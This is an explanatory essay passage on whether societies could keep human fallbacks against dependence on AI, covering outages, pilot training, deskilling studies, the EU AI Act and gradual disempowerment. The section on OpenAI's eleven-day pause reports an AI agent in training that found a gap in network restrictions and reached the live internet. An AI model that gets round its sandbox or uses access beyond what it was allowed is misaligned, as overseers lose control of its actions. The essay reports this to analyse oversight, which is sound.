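Celestial navigation has occasionally mattered. GPS World retells a story by Don Jewell, whose reconnaissance aircraft suffered a massive electrical failure over the Pacific. He used a sextant to work out its speed and heading.

The Navy's change of mind counts against the claim that nobody can reverse any part of their dependence on a technology. A large organisation saw that it relied too heavily on one system and recovered some of the skill it had given up, probably with help from people who could still teach it. But the Navy kept GPS, so Kaczynski could reply that it had only added a backup.

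An outage tests a fallback better than a training course does. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Some airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, so their passengers could still fly. Delta Air Lines had a harder problem because the software that assigned crews to flights could not keep up with all the changes. Delta had enough crew members but still cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

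Almost anyone can write out a boarding pass, but assigning thousands of pilots and cabin crew is much harder because each has to be in the right city, hold the right qualifications and have had enough rest. Someone who had done this by hand for thirty years might have managed a few dozen flights, but not a whole airline's. Delta's difficulty therefore fits the complexity claim better than the disuse claim. Its software was not an AI agent, but companies are likely to give agents many jobs like this.

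A fallback can be another machine instead of a person. A second system that did not run on Windows, for example, might have protected Delta without anyone having to relearn anything. But an organisation that relies on a second machine needs to check that the two would not fail together, and the surest way to check is to switch the main one off for a day when little is at stake.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

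On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI ended that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident.

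The pause is evidence against the fatalistic view that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. Its main rival, Anthropic, said in August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay could have been expensive.

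However, a developer can pause training without finding anyone to do the AI's work, because no patients or passengers depend on a model that is still in training. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI kept its customer-facing products running during the summer pause. OpenAI's managers could also make the decision by themselves, and they knew what they had to fix before resuming. To stop using AI, a society would need thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies to act, each with enough trained people to take over.

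Developers may lose some of this advantage as they come to rely on AI themselves. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. On that measure, the company would lose at least two-thirds of its research output if it paused every agent. It might also want those agents to help find and fix the fault that led to the pause.

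An eleven-day pause is too short to test the lock-in claim, since Kaczynski accepted that people could hold a technology back for a while. The pause shows that one company could stop briefly to fix a specific fault. It is much weaker evidence that the company or its customers could stop for a year.

### Practising without the machine

If people are the fallback, they have to stay in practice. Since 2019, American rules have required airlines to train pilots to fly by hand in several demanding situations, including instrument arrivals and the loss of airspeed readings.

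Recent practice does seem to preserve manual flying skills. In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The researchers did not choose who flew which routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also did not test the American rule or establish how much practice is enough.

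Practice takes pilots' time and expensive simulators, and airlines could use both to train the wrong skill. The 747 pilots could still steer well but had trouble keeping track of where they were, and an hour of steering by hand would have done little to help with that.

Hospitals could schedule days without AI. This may be enough to preserve doctors' skills, but the evidence is mixed. The endoscopists in Poland and Japan in effect worked this way, and their unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan.

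It would also harm some patients. The Polish doctors' detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with AI than without it. If a centre with the same gap did 200 of its 1,000 yearly examinations without AI, it would miss adenomas in about six more patients a year (200 × 0.029). A radiologist can avoid most of this harm by reading each scan before looking at the AI's reading. The AI can still catch her mistakes, but it no longer saves her much time.

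In the Turkish school experiment, students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no clear loss of learning. But Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling* that withholding answers may cause weaker students to lose motivation and depend more on the system, and that students may get round the restriction if they have access to an ordinary chatbot.

### Feedback on how people use AI

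Maier and Schwabe's team tried letting people get answers from AI while showing them how they were using those answers. In August 2026, they gave 704 adults in the UK ten fraction problems to practise on, then a six-problem test without AI. Most participants could consult a chatbot while they practised. It explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only when asked.

After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people judge their own thinking. This was a short AI-written message about how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. It included no instruction to ask for less help. Other participants earned points based on how much of the work they did. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had used no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked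 for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 146 | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

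People who got feedback had about half the odds of asking for a full answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and about one and a half times the odds of solving a test problem (1.51). They solved roughly 65 per cent of the test problems, compared with 60 per cent for people who had the chatbot without feedback. The feedback seems to have interrupted a habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one about 70 per cent of the time, and people with feedback about 56 per cent. The points made people use the chatbot less but did not improve their test results.

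These results are promising but uncertain. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The usual 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for asking for answers and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, so the feedback may have had little or no effect. The chatbot without the feedback also did no clear harm, perhaps because fewer than 40 per cent of the people in that group asked for a full answer. At best, the feedback brought people to about the level of those who had practised without AI. The test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether any benefit lasts.

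This kind of feedback is much less of a burden than a day without AI, because it takes a few seconds to read and nobody has to give up the help. But an engineer whose employer rewards finished work has less reason to act on it than someone who has just learned they will be tested.

### What European law asks of overseers

Employers might do more to preserve skill if the law required it. The European Union's AI Act has an article on what staff should know about AI and another on human oversight.

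Article 4 concerns "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills and knowledge that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. It originally required organisations that provided or used AI to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In 2026, the EU changed this to a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The new text, printed alongside the old in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller companies.

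Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. The amendments did not change this article. Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

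A radiologist could satisfy Article 4 by knowing how AI systems fail, even if she could no longer read a scan herself. Article 26 might require her to be able to read one, depending on how regulators and courts interpret "necessary competence", but it does not require her employer to test or maintain that skill. Under Article 14, she must be able to decide against using the system and to stop it. None of the three articles requires the hospital to employ enough radiologists to continue the work without the system.

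Of these three articles, only the softened Article 4 applies as of December 2026. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) confirmed, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. Those rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market, so its oversight rules would not cover a training run like the one OpenAI stopped.

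### Competition and gradual disempowerment

A primitivist could accept that these measures work but reply that most organisations won't keep them up. Kaczynski wrote that the owner of a small business often has to adopt a new technology to remain competitive. The same pressure could lead a firm to stop practising without AI.

Suppose a firm produces 100 units of value a year with AI, and regular practice without it would cost 5 units a year. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI fails badly, in which case the firm will lose 30 units more if its staff are out of practice. Practice therefore saves the firm an average of 3 units a year (0.10 × 30), which is less than it costs, so skipping it is a sensible business decision.

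Suppose the same failure would also cost the firm's customers 40 units. Practice would then save the firm and its customers a combined average of 7 units a year (0.10 × 70), more than the 5 it costs. The firm still has no reason to pay for it, and if it does, it may lose business to rivals that don't.

A law can solve this problem if it covers all the competitors. No American airline loses business by training its pilots in manual flying when every other American airline has to do so too. AI developers compete across borders, which makes a common rule harder to agree on. Such a rule would have to cover safety monitoring like that described in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, because a rival that skipped comparable monitoring could spend that computing power on making its models more capable.

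Kaczynski also thought laws would give way. He compared freedom to a weak landowner whose powerful neighbour keeps demanding land, settles each time for half of what he demanded, and eventually has all of it. The EU adopted Articles 4 and 14, then about two years later softened the first and postponed the second, partly because of the cost to business, as Kaczynski would have expected. But the same amendments banned AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so European legislators were still willing to add restrictions when they saw a serious harm.

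"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a deeper form of lock-in. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can resist if a government treats them badly enough. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the people in charge of these institutions have less reason to consider everyone else. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another. For example, companies that earn their money with AI can lobby for laws that let them use more of it.

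Kulveit and colleagues give a fuller account of the drift that Kaczynski described in paragraph 173. It can happen without any AI seizing power or anyone losing a skill, so preserving people's skills would not be enough to prevent it. An accountant may be as good as ever, but threatening to resign gives her no leverage once her employer no longer needs accountants. The drift could also weaken oversight, because a company whose income depends on its AI agents may overrule the people who want to stop them, however skilled those people are.

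The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is mainly theoretical, and people can have influence without being needed as workers. Pensioners have a great deal of political power in many rich democracies because they vote and own property. This is only partly reassuring, since those countries' governments still need other people's work. The argument also doesn't imply that the loss of influence is inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure and protect human influence.

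### Technologies that people have limited

The Amish, a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people mostly in the United States, have been selective about technology for more than a century. Each congregation of a few dozen families agrees on its own rules. In many settlements, members may ride in a car but not own one. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the Amish decided around 1910 not to have telephones in their homes, and later allowed shared telephones in small outbuildings. Many Amish farmers run machinery from an engine at the barn but work the fields with horses, so they still know how to farm with horses.

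The Amish are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can use modern technology in moderation. Accepting a telephone has not led them to accept the rest of modern technology, and their numbers have roughly doubled every twenty years. They judge a technology by what it would do to their community, which is close to how primitivists say people ought to judge it.

But the Amish depend on the society around them for factory-made goods and modern hospitals, so their restraint does not show that a whole country could do the same. They also set many of their limits before they relied on the technology, and most members grew up with the rules. A hospital that has replaced six of its eight radiologists with AI would be setting limits after it had come to rely on the technology. The Amish's restraint also would not protect them from a serious failure of AI that other people built and were supposed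 to oversee.

Whole countries have also set limits. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in 2024, although hardly anyone there still uses cash for everyday shopping. The right preserves a fallback for when electronic payments fail, and it prevents shops from saving money by refusing cash. Germany got about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power around 2000 and closed its last reactors in 2023. Kaczynski could answer that Germany replaced nuclear power with more advanced technology, since wind and solar now supply much of its electricity. He could not say the same of Concorde, whose passengers went back to slower aircraft when it stopped flying in 2003.

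Few people depended on Concorde, and other aircraft already flew the same routes. Germany had other sources of electricity when it gave up nuclear power, but no modern country has given up electricity itself. The lock-in claim isn't true of every technology, but it is fairly plausible for those that nearly everything else depends on, and AI may become one of them.

Overseers need to be able to refuse a particular AI system, though, and seldom need to switch off all AI. If the hospital's scan-reading AI develops a fault, the hospital could go back to last year's version or switch to another company's AI, and its patients would not have to wait for six new radiologists. The hospital would depend on AI as much as before, which is what troubles primitivists, but it could still stop using a faulty system.

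Replacing the AI would not help if the other systems had the same fault, as they might if their developers had used the same scans to train them. The hospital would need radiologists who could read scans without AI to discover that the replacement was no better and to treat the most urgent patients in the meantime. Two radiologists who had stayed in practice could decide which patients should not wait and treat 100 a day, though they could not read all 400 scans.
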